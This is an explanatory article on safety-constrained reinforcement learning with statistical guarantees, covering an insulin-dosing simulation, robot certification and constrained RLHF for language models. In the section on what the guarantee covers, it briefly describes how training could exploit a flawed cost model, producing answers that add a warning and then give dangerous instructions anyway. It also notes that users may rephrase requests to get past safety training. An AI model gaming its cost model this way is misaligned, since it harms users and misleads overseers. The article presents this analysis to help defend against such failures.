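Thomas and colleagues solved this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c, then computing a lower bound on the average of the capped values. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. A high threshold brings back the huge range and a low one discards too much of the return, so the method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound. In the car problem, the best threshold was around 100 and the lower bound was 0.154, not far below the observed average.

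This works only for lower bounds. To limit a harm, engineers can put a lower bound on a measure of its absence, such as the share of trips without a near miss.

The bootstrap, like Student's t-test, gives a tighter but only approximate bound. It resamples the recorded data many times (2,000 in this work) and uses the spread of the resulting averages to judge how far the observed average might be from the true one. In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with a few very large values, like those that importance sampling produces. Over 100,000 trials at each sample size, the capped bound was never wrong, so it was much more cautious than the allowed 5 per cent error rate required. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5 per cent at every sample size. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached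 5 per cent as they grew.

Approximate bounds can need much less data than strict ones. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says the bootstrap improves data efficiency by an order of magnitude over strict inequalities. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

However, whether the t-test is cautious, as it was in that comparison, depends on what is being measured. Most samples contain too few of the rare, heavily weighted episodes, so the average is usually too low. This makes a lower bound on reward cautious, but it makes an upper bound on harm unsafe. Suppose the ten-step policy above causes harm only when it takes its preferred action every time. In the 38 per cent of datasets with no such episode, the estimated harm and its t-based upper bound are both zero, although the policy would cause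 harm in 35 per cent of episodes. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) also describes the t-test as unsuitable here, because it estimates the variance from the same unevenly weighted data.

### From evaluation to improvement

The policy improvement paper used these bounds to test whether candidate policies met a minimum expected return. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to choose a candidate and the rest to test it.

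With little data, the search tended to find policies that looked excellent on the candidate data and then failed the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore restricted the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

mixture = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy

The algorithm chooses α, between 0 and 1, by testing candidates on parts of the candidate data that it left out of the search. Using a mixture also limits the size of the weights, but it makes the improvement smaller. With α = 0.25, the probability of the preferred action in the ten-step example is 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the largest weight falls from 357 to about 6.

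A second version of the algorithm runs repeatedly, so that each accepted policy collects data for the next improvement. The paper originally gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k runs. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to min{1, kδ}. With δ = 0.05, the limit after ten runs is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

### The insulin problem

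The reinforcement learning example in the 2019 *Science* paper was insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, a condition in which the body produces too little insulin to control blood sugar. Injecting too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over the years. Injecting too much can make it dangerously low, with effects ranging from sweating and confusion to coma and death.

Many patients use a bolus calculator, a program that recommends a dose before each meal. Thomas and colleagues used this formula:

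dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

Blood sugar is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), carbohydrate is in grams and the dose is in units of insulin. The target was 108 mg/dL. CR is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the drop in blood sugar that one unit is expected to produce. If blood sugar is 158, the meal has 60 grams of carbohydrate, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the formula gives (158 − 108)/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units. Smaller values of CR and CF mean larger doses.

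The right values of CR and CF differ between patients, so the task was to find good ones for one simulated adult. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the metabolic simulator used as a substitute for animal trials. An episode was one day with three meals of random size at random times. The policy chose CR and CF once a day, so each episode's importance weight was a single ratio instead of a long product.

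The return r averages a penalty over every minute of the day. If g is the blood sugar at that minute, the penalty is:

- (g − 108)² / 1623 when g is below 108
- (g − 108)² / 3246 when g is 108 or above

The return is minus the average penalty, so the best possible return is zero. A glucose level below the target gets twice the penalty of one equally far above it. For example, the penalty is 0.89 at 70 mg/dL and 0.44 at 146 mg/dL.

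The measure of harm uses a second return, r₁, which keeps the penalty below 108 and sets the penalty above it to zero. A day with no reading below the target has an r₁ of zero, and low readings make it negative. The behavioural constraint was the comparison with the present policy described earlier, applied to r₁:

g(θ) = E[r₁ | present policy] − E[r₁ | θ] ≤ 0

The return already penalised low blood sugar, but fewer high readings could compensate for more low ones, which the constraint does not allow.

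### Testing 27 candidates on the same data

The present policy was random. In the experiment, a doctor proposed a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the calculator drew new values from these ranges every morning. Without this variation, the records would have contained no data on other settings. On a chart with CR along one side and CF along the other, the doctor's ranges form a rectangle. Each of the 27 candidate policies was a rectangle inside it with a quarter of the area, from which the calculator would draw its daily values instead.

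The ordinary importance sampling weight is 4 on days when the settings fell inside the candidate's rectangle and 0 on all other days. The algorithm uses a variant that drops the days with zero weight and rescales the others, which here gives a plain average over the days inside the rectangle. With 150 days of records, each candidate would have about 38 days to average.

The algorithm then computes 28 bounds with Student's t-test: an upper bound on the expected r₁ of the present policy and a lower bound for each of the 27 candidates. A candidate passes if its lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound for the present policy.

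The algorithm divides δ among its tests, as described earlier for short lists of policies. Each of the 28 bounds has at most a 0.05/28 (about 0.18 per cent) chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5 per cent.

This rule, known as the union bound, holds even though the bounds use the same data. It covers all 27 candidates in advance, so the algorithm can choose any candidate that passes and doesn't need to split the data.

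As a made-up example, suppose r₁ averages −0.05 over 150 days under the present policy, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and −0.01 over the 38 days inside one rectangle, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The upper bound for the present policy is −0.05 + 2.96 × 0.08/√150, or about −0.031. The lower bound for the candidate is −0.01 − 3.11 × 0.02/√38, or about −0.020, which is higher, so the candidate passes. With only 30 days of records and the same average and standard deviation, the upper bound for the present policy would be about −0.004. The candidate's average, and therefore its lower bound, is below that, so it would fail.

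Allowing for many candidates widens the bounds. With plenty of data, the multiplier in the t-test is about 2.9 for 28 bounds, compared with 2.0 for the two bounds needed for a single candidate. The multiplier grows slowly, reaching 3.9 for 1,000 candidates, but Thomas and colleagues recommend the method mainly for users with a few ideas about how to improve the current policy.

The researchers also used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise. The algorithm subtracts the model's prediction for each day, which removes some of the variation due to the settings, and then adds back the model's average. The model was too inaccurate to choose a treatment, because the settings that scored best in it caused frequent low blood sugar in the simulated patient. It was still useful as a correction, although the results without it were only slightly weaker.

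### What happened in the simulated trials

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from a few days to a year. They compared the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with an otherwise similar one that had no constraint and output the candidate with the highest estimated return.

The unconstrained algorithm often chose a policy that increased low blood sugar, even though its return penalised low blood sugar. One reason is that blood sugar varies so much from day to day that a poor policy can look like the best of 27 after a month or two. Some of the policies it chose even had a lower expected return than the current one. A heavier penalty on low blood sugar would not prevent this kind of error.

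The constrained algorithm never increased low blood sugar in any trial. It sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data, and always did after about five months. With no failures in 200 trials, the failure rate for a given amount of data is unlikely to be above 1.5 per cent, well within the 5 per cent allowed. Every policy it returned also improved the expected return, although no constraint required this.

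The guarantee caused little delay. The unconstrained algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before at least 95 per cent of its policies were safe, and the constrained one began to return policies frequently at about the same point. For most of the period in which changing the treatment would have been risky, the constrained algorithm returned few or no policies.

Both algorithms had to stay within the doctor's range, so the range alone does not explain the difference. The range included both good settings, with CR around 10, and harmful ones, with CR around 8.5, so the patient would sometimes receive harmful settings during data collection. The constraint applies to the policy that the algorithm returns, and the doctor remains responsible for safety before then.

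### Other constraints and other patients

The constrained algorithm reduced the time spent with low blood sugar from its initial 1.02 per cent of the day, but it often increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which no constraint ruled out. For this patient and this range of settings, any change that reduced one problem made the other worse.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with three other constraints, using 32 trials for each amount of data:

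- **No more time below 70 mg/dL.** The algorithm again kept failures well below 5 per cent, but it needed more data. The original measure registers every reading below 108, whereas many days have no reading below 70 and so provide little information.
- **No more time above 180 mg/dL.** The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. The researchers checked all 27 candidates and found that each one either broke the constraint or lowered the expected return, so there was no acceptable improvement to find.
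- **No lower expected return.** The algorithm met this constraint too, while the unconstrained one sometimes returned policies that did worse than the present one.

When it started from a worse range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar, although the constraint covered only low blood sugar. A user therefore cannot tell from the constraint alone whether a harm it doesn't cover will rise or fall.

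All these trials used one simulated adult. The researchers also tested the four constraints on all ten adults in the simulator, with the same starting range for everyone, although it suited some badly. For every adult and every constraint, the chance of a harmful change stayed well below 5 per cent. With the limit on high blood sugar, the algorithm usually produced no policy for eight of the ten, because their expected return could not improve within the constraint.

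Thomas and colleagues warn against treating patients with the current algorithm or its policies. The dosing formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulations left out physical activity. A clinical version would need a better formula, measures of harm chosen by medical experts and further simulations of the exact system patients would use. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a guarantee for one individual is possible with a realistic amount of data.

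A later tutorial, Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, repeats the exercise with different software and another simulated adult, and warns individuals not to use it to change their own treatment. It replaces the list of 27 candidates with a search over rectangles of any position and size. The search kept shrinking the rectangle until it contained only a few recorded days, which happened to be good ones. A penalty on small rectangles did not fully solve the problem, so the tutorial fixes the area at a third of the original range and searches only over the position.

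### Working with unknown partners

Importance sampling worked well for insulin because there was one decision per episode. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) addresses longer episodes in which the learner also has to work with partners it has never met. In the paper's motivating example, several robots share a warehouse. The engineers control only one of them, and some of the others drive cautiously while some drive recklessly.

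The engineers supply recorded episodes, a list of candidate policies and a list of the types of partner they might face. From one part of the data, the algorithm works out which type best matches each partner's recorded actions and how the environment responds. It uses these to estimate a Q-function for each candidate. The rest of the data goes into a doubly robust estimate, which combines the Q-function with importance sampling. For a single decision it is:

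estimate = V̂ + w × (observed outcome − Q̂(a))

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates, and w is the usual weight. Suppose a model of the delivery robot estimates the near-miss rate in the short corridor as 12 per cent instead of the true 10. For the policy that takes this corridor on 90 per cent of trips, V̂ is 0.108. The second term averages 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.10 − 0.12), or −0.018, which brings the estimate down to the correct 0.09. The weights now multiply only the model's errors instead of the full outcomes, so the estimate is much less noisy when the model is good. Even a bad model does not bias the estimate, as long as the old policy's probabilities are known.

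As in the insulin experiment, the algorithm divides δ by the number of candidates and returns the best one that passes the safety check. Zorzi and colleagues used three simulated games to compare it with a method that skipped the check and a version that used importance sampling without a model.

In a three-player coordination game, the constraint required a minimum level of agreement between players, with δ = 0.15. The method without a check chose an unacceptable policy in 10 to 25 per cent of runs, depending on the amount of data, while the doubly robust version never chose one. With the t-test, the doubly robust version returned a policy in about a quarter of runs after only 20 episodes. The version without a model was also safe, but mainly because it rarely returned a policy.

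The other two games were larger. In a two-player version of blackjack, with 8,192 combinations of state and action, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies. With very small datasets, the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy, while the version with a strict bound did not. In a foraging game with more than 31,000 combinations, the t-test version returned a policy in about 75 per cent of runs with 10,000 episodes, and it never returned an unacceptable one. However, this game had only ten runs for each combination of dataset size and recorded policy, too few to rule out occasional failures.

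The method requires calculating a Q-function exactly, which limits it to problems of roughly this size. Zorzi and colleagues tried neural networks and other approximations without success. The method also assumes that the partners behave the same way after the data are collected as before.

### Certification in a simulator

If engineers have a good simulator, they can run the new policy in it and don't need weights. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) does this for simulated walking and running robots. At the paper's settings, the method certifies with at least 99 per cent confidence that the policy breaks a safety rule or falls short of a stated minimum return in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. A scenario is a starting position plus any random disturbances.

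The algorithm trains a neural network on a small set of scenarios, then tests it on random new ones. If the network fails in any of them, the algorithm adds those scenarios to the training set and starts again. It issues a certificate only after an unbroken run of successes, and it returns no solution if it runs out of computing time.

A single test at this level would need 459 successes in a row, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000. The longer run matters because the algorithm may test many versions before one passes, and a policy that fails in slightly more than 1 per cent of scenarios has about one chance in 23,000 of succeeding in 1,000 in a row.

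The simulated humanoid had a certified minimum return of 12,240. The best ordinary learning method in the comparison had a reported average of 11,888, with no certificate. For a four-legged robot, however, the certified minimum was 6,505, below the best reported average of 10,133. In six tasks with a speed limit, the certified policies had no recorded violations. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits only the expected cost, averaged between 0.22 and 20.46 violations there.

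The researchers also ran the safety part of the test on 25 publicly available policies from standard learning methods. Only six passed, and the other 19 had high average returns but were not reliable enough.

Certification took far more computing than the ordinary methods, which needed between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card. The humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. The certificate applies only to the simulator. Adding 1 per cent random noise to the robot's sensors and motors lowered the humanoid's certified minimum to 10,978, but a real robot can differ from its simulation in ways this noise does not reproduce. Curcio and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

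## Constraining harmful answers in language-model training

A language model is a policy too. The state is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers often simplify this by treating a whole answer as one action, so an episode is one prompt and one answer. The usual way to train on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

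Pr(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when they differ by 2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version, because otherwise the scores tend to keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Safe RLHF

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply does more of what the user asked but is more harmful than a refusal. People who have to pick the better reply overall must weigh helpfulness against harm, and they will do so differently.

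Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

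The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harm judgements to train a cost model, which gives each answer a cost C. Training on the harm rankings pushes C higher for the more harmful of two answers, and training on the safety labels pushes it above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

Ideally, every answer a model might write would have a cost of zero or less. This is hard to guarantee, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier during training. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If nine answers cost −2 each and a tenth costs 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

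The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through three rounds of this training. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the answers became more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data, so the improvement comes from the new data as well as the constraint.

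In a separate test, Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. They trained a model with each weight and asked GPT-4 to judge the answers. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier.

### High-Confidence RLHF

Safe RLHF aims for an average cost below the limit, but doesn't bound the chance of missing it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian constraint to deal with this. Their method, High-Confidence RLHF, measures undesirable behaviour as:

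g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − d

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and d is the cost limit, which can be zero or negative because costs can be negative. The user also chooses δ, as in any Seldonian algorithm.

The algorithm splits the prompts into one set for training a candidate and another for the safety test. During training, it uses a stricter constraint than the test will:

mean(C) + K × s ≤ d, where K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_m / √m

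Here, s is the standard deviation of the costs, B is the number of answers in a training batch, and m is the number of prompts in the safety test. The multipliers t_B and t_m come from Student's t-distribution. The first term of K allows for the noise in small batches, and the second is the doubled margin from the basic Seldonian design. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because these balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments.

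Suppose a batch has 128 answers and the test has 4,000, with δ = 0.1 and s = 10. K is then about 0.5, so with d = 0 the average cost during training must be about −5 or lower. The test adds a margin of only 0.2 (1.28 × 10/√4,000), so a candidate with an average cost of −1 on the test prompts would pass easily. Most of the extra strictness comes from the batch term. Because the constraint includes s, training also puts extra pressure on answers with unusually high costs.

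For the safety test, the candidate model answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. A language model can write thousands of answers that no user ever sees, so this is much easier than testing an insulin policy on old records and doesn't require importance sampling. The algorithm then applies the usual test to the scores. The printed algorithm omits d from this test, which is correct only when d is zero. If the result is "No Solution Found", the developers can keep using the original model.

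Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds the limit with probability at most δ, if the average score in the test follows a normal distribution. This assumption makes the method quasi-Seldonian. They also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the costs to lie within a known range.

### How often it returned a safe model

The experiments used three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harm.

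To measure the failure rate, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with d = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from the full dataset. Every run returned a model, and none of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large set of other prompts.

With no failures in 30 independent runs, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above 9.5 per cent, just under the 10 per cent allowed. But all the candidates were already safe by this measure before the test, so the experiment is evidence that the stricter training constraint works, but little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

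The comparison with Safe RLHF used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced one model at each of five limits:

| Cost limit d | Safe RLHF | High-Confidence RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | met | met |
| −4 | met | met |
| −7 | met | met |
| −9 | exceeded | met |
| −12 | exceeded | met |

Chittepu and colleagues point out that a single run at each limit cannot establish a failure rate. One would also expect this result from training with a margin. Safe RLHF with a target of −14 might well have met a limit of −9. But the developers would have had to guess how much margin to leave, and the method has no test for whether they had left enough.

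The researchers also had a separate language model, GPT-4o mini, compare answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama 3.2-3B, it rated the High-Confidence RLHF answer less harmful for 46 prompts and the Safe RLHF answer less harmful for 29, with 25 ties. It rated the High-Confidence RLHF answer more helpful for 55 prompts and less helpful for 30. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The lead of 46 to 29 could be partly luck, but there was no sign that the stricter constraint made the models less helpful.

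### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the cost model's score, which Chittepu and colleagues call expected harmfulness. Their proof takes the cost model as given, but cost models make mistakes. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the crowdworkers' safe and unsafe labels 86 per cent of the time and with their harm rankings 70 per cent of the time.

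Testing on held-out prompts protects against a candidate that looks safe only on its training prompts, but it does not reveal mistakes in the cost model. Suppose the cost model gives a low score to any dangerous instructions that begin with a warning. Reinforcement learning will then favour answers that add a warning and give the instructions anyway. The candidate will answer the held-out prompts in the same way, and it will pass because the same cost model scores those answers.

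The limit d is also hard to choose, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used. A comparison depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. Zero is therefore not necessarily the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Before choosing d, a user would have to read answers with costs near the proposed limit and decide whether they are acceptable.

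Developers could narrow this gap by having people judge the candidate's held-out answers and defining g as the share judged harmful minus a tolerance. By the calculation given earlier, about 300 answers, none judged harmful, would support a limit of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee would then cover harm as those people judge it, and a flaw in the cost model could make a candidate fail but could not help it pass. This would not settle what counts as harm, since the crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study disagreed on a third of the harmlessness comparisons. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses the same gap for rewards with an algorithm that gives high-confidence guarantees about a policy's performance without direct knowledge of the true reward.

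The guarantee also covers only an average over prompts. The user could choose another g, such as the share of answers with a cost above zero. Each answer would then count as 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality would apply. With 4,000 answers and δ = 0.1, the margin would be 1.7 percentage points. If 40 of the answers had a cost above zero, the developers could conclude that the true share is at most 2.7 per cent, but not that any particular answer is safe.

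Finally, the guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues say that harmful requests may become more common after release and users may rephrase them to avoid detection. They leave this problem to future work, so the δ in their theorem does not apply to someone searching for a prompt that gets round the training.

### Limiting the worst answers

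Much of the later work tries to replace the limit on average harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use "safety compensation" to describe how a model can meet such a limit by being too restrictive on some prompts while staying unsafe on others. Their method penalises the violation on each prompt separately, so extra caution on one prompt can't offset harm on another.

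*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. With 100 answers from the original model and 100 from the new one, the method would sort each set by cost and compare the two rank by rank. If the 90th answer has a cost of 12 in the old list and 5 in the new one, the gap at that rank is 7. The average gap must be at least 10, counting any rank where the new model is worse as zero. Users can weight some ranks more than others. To limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, the researchers counted only the highest-cost tenth.

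The constraint ignores the ranks where the new model is worse. A model that lowers the cost by 20 at 60 of the 100 ranks therefore has an average gap of 12 and meets the constraint, even if its five worst answers are more harmful than before. The proof of lower risk holds only if such reversals disappear. The researchers report that reversals typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three random seeds each. The cost model classified 55 per cent of answers as safe before this training, 93 per cent after Safe RLHF and 97 per cent with the CVaR weighting. Equal weights (92 per cent) and a version that focused on a single rank (88 per cent) did worse than Safe RLHF.

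The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and a lower helpfulness score from the reward model, although its worst answers had lower costs. A developer who cares mostly about rare, severe harms might accept that trade-off. In GPT-4o mini's comparisons on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 29 per cent of prompts, lost on 25 per cent and tied on the rest. A version that gives steadily more weight to higher-cost answers won by a wider margin, 28 per cent to 20. These gains are small, and the method has no held-out safety test, so it doesn't limit the chance of returning a model that breaks the constraint.

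### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a reinforcement learning stage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, show how to do without all three. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers directly, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. DPO relies on a formula for the ideal policy:

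π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

π_ref is the model before this training, and β controls how far the new model may move away from it. Kim and colleagues set the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity, which makes the exponential zero, so the ideal policy never gives an unsafe answer. Suppose a prompt has two safe answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.5. If the safe answers have equal rewards, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.

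Nobody can put infinity into a training set, but Kim and colleagues prove that reordering the data has the same effect:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is left out.

The training objective also has an adjustable margin, Δ, that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. *BSO* (2026) criticises this margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the original problem, but Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the ideal policy unchanged.

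This is a constraint on every answer, which Safe RLHF abandoned as too difficult. However, the proof is about the ideal policy, which training on about 27,000 pairs can only approximate. Kim and colleagues report that almost 100 per cent of answers in their own experiments were safe, but that the model became more conservative.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, got much worse results when they used SafeDPO as a baseline. A cost model rated only 45 to 47 per cent of its answers harmless, and the results varied widely between runs. They started from a different model, which they had fine-tuned on about 1,000 general instructions, so the two studies are not directly comparable. The difference at least suggests that SafeDPO's success depends on the starting model and data.

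Their own method requires the probability of a refusal to be above a minimum for every unsafe training prompt and below a maximum for every safe one. Within those limits, the model should stay as close as possible to a version that is helpful but unsafe. Each example has its own multiplier, as each state did in the methods described earlier. A request for a weapon may need a much larger multiplier when it is disguised as fiction than when it is made bluntly.

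Hounie and colleagues compared a limit on each example with a limit on the average, using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With a limit on each example, the model refused all the held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on harmless instructions fell by 5 per cent. An average limit that achieved the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9 per cent. Among the worst 5 per cent of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09 with individual limits and 0.31 with an average limit. On a separate set of prompts, the cost model rated 96 per cent of answers harmless with individual limits, compared with 53 and 78 per cent with two versions of the average limit.

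When the researchers tightened the average limit on another task, ranking search results, the largest violations hardly changed. Because all examples shared one multiplier, tightening the limit mostly improved examples that already met it.

The limits on some examples may be impossible to meet without ruining the model, for instance because the examples are mislabelled. A relaxed version of the method lets these examples miss their limits, with a penalty that the user sets. The resulting model stayed closer to the helpful original, but the share of harmless answers fell from 96 per cent to 77 or 60 per cent, depending on the penalty.

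The researchers also applied individual limits to a choice AI agents often face between calling a software tool, answering directly, asking the user for more information and explaining that no suitable tool is available. Average limits made a small model better at recognising requests it couldn't fulfil but worse at asking follow-up questions. Individual limits improved both skills more evenly. The test was multiple-choice, so it does not cover the harm an agent might do after choosing a tool.

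Like the CVaR method, this one lacks a Seldonian guarantee. It enforces limits on the training examples, and Hounie and colleagues rely on experiments to show similar results on new examples. They leave a statistical bound to future work. In principle, developers could add a held-out safety test to the method.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, combine DPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Their method saves memory by training two models instead of three, and they prove bounds on how far the result can exceed the cost limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a continuing series of exchanges as one constrained problem, whereas Safe RLHF handles one prompt and one answer at a time. A limit on total cost across the exchanges could in principle account for harm that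 builds up over several answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

### Use at leading laboratories

These papers contain little evidence about the largest AI developers. Their experiments use open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Most of the researchers work at universities, although SafeDPO comes from LG AI Research and High-Confidence RLHF has a co-author at Sony AI.

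Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 paper reviews how some large developers handled safety in earlier work. OpenAI's early instruction-following models used a single reward model, which learned the trade-off between helpfulness and harm from people's overall preferences. Anthropic also used a single reward model, but trained it on separate data about helpfulness and harm. DeepMind, and later OpenAI, combined the outputs of separate models.

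Accounts differ on whether Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained with safety as a constraint. Chittepu and colleagues list it in their review among systems that used a safety model as a constraint, but their introduction groups it with those that mixed two scores by rule of thumb. Dai and colleagues describe it as needing weights adjusted by hand. The evidence shows that large developers have scored safety separately from helpfulness, but not that any of them has trained a released model under a constraint with a stated δ. It covers work published between 2022 and 2024, so current practice may be different.

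## When the guarantee fails or no policy is returned

Even when a constraint describes the harm correctly, the algorithm can return no policy or an unsafe one. There may be too little data, the algorithm may have used the test data before, or the world may have changed since the data were collected. Each problem has its own warning signs and remedies.

### Too little data for a rare harm

Scarce data usually shows up as an algorithm repeatedly returning "No Solution Found" (NSF) even though the records contain little or no harm. Suppose a robot's owner wants 95 per cent confidence that collisions happen on fewer than one trip in 10,000. With an exact binomial bound, about 30,000 independent collision-free trips are enough. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 million, because its margin doesn't shrink when collisions are rare. Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the number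 of trips needed by ten for the binomial bound and by 100 for Hoeffding's.

A robot that makes 50 trips a day would need 600 days to complete 30,000. Even a policy with a true collision rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by completing them without a collision. A test planned from the start to allow one collision needs about 47,000 trips and raises the chance of passing to 31 per cent. Old records from a different policy usually provide even less information, because importance sampling makes the estimates noisier.

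The easiest remedy is to use a tighter confidence bound. Engineers can also limit a more frequent event that precedes the harm, such as a near miss, or run the policy in a simulator, but then the guarantee covers only near misses or simulated trips. If these remedies fail, the user has to accept a looser limit or keep the present policy.

Thomas and colleagues reject dropping the constraint and using an ordinary algorithm. They mention a weaker standard, under which nobody could use the available data to show with high confidence that the returned solution is unacceptable. This would protect a developer from a charge of negligence, but it does much less to protect the people at risk. With a limit of 5 per cent, a policy that caused harm in 6 of 100 test episodes would meet the standard, because 100 episodes are too few to show with high confidence that its true rate of harm is above 5 per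 cent. Thomas and colleagues consider such guarantees unsatisfying.

### Approximate bounds and severe harms

Student's t-test can make the opposite mistake and approve a policy because the data happen to contain no harm. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 1,000 and no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 0.1, twice the limit of 0.05. The chance that 500 test episodes include no harm is 61 per cent. If they include none, the upper bound is zero, as it was with ten harmless episodes, and the policy passes. The test needs about 3,000 episodes to bring the failure rate for this policy down to the user's limit of 5 per cent.

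Skewed costs and uneven importance weights cause a milder version of this problem. Engineers can check for it by adding one severe episode to the data. In the example, this raises the bound from 0 to 0.53, which shows that 500 episodes are too few for the t-test.

If no episode can cost more than 100, the average cost is at most 100 times the probability of harm. Engineers can bound that probability with the binomial distribution, and about 6,000 harmless episodes would then support the limit of 0.05. But this method treats every small harm as if it were the worst possible one. When small harms are common, a bound that uses the observed variance may work better. *SNPL*, a 2025 method for choosing among many policies, uses one called the empirical Bernstein bound. For a single policy and a single cost, the margin is:

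s√(2 ln(3/(2δ)) / m) + 3R ln(3/(2δ)) / m

Here s is the observed standard deviation, m is the number of episodes and R is the largest possible range of the cost. The second term stays above zero even when s is zero, so a run of harmless episodes can't produce a bound of zero. With R = 100, meeting the limit takes about 20,400 harmless episodes, compared with about 6 million for Hoeffding's inequality.

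A user may not know that an algorithm relies on an approximation. Thomas and colleagues warn that a researcher could publish a quasi-Seldonian algorithm whose assumptions are so false that using it would be irresponsible. They ask researchers to state such assumptions clearly, and their own t-test algorithm is printed with a list of its assumptions at the top.

### Finding out why there is no solution

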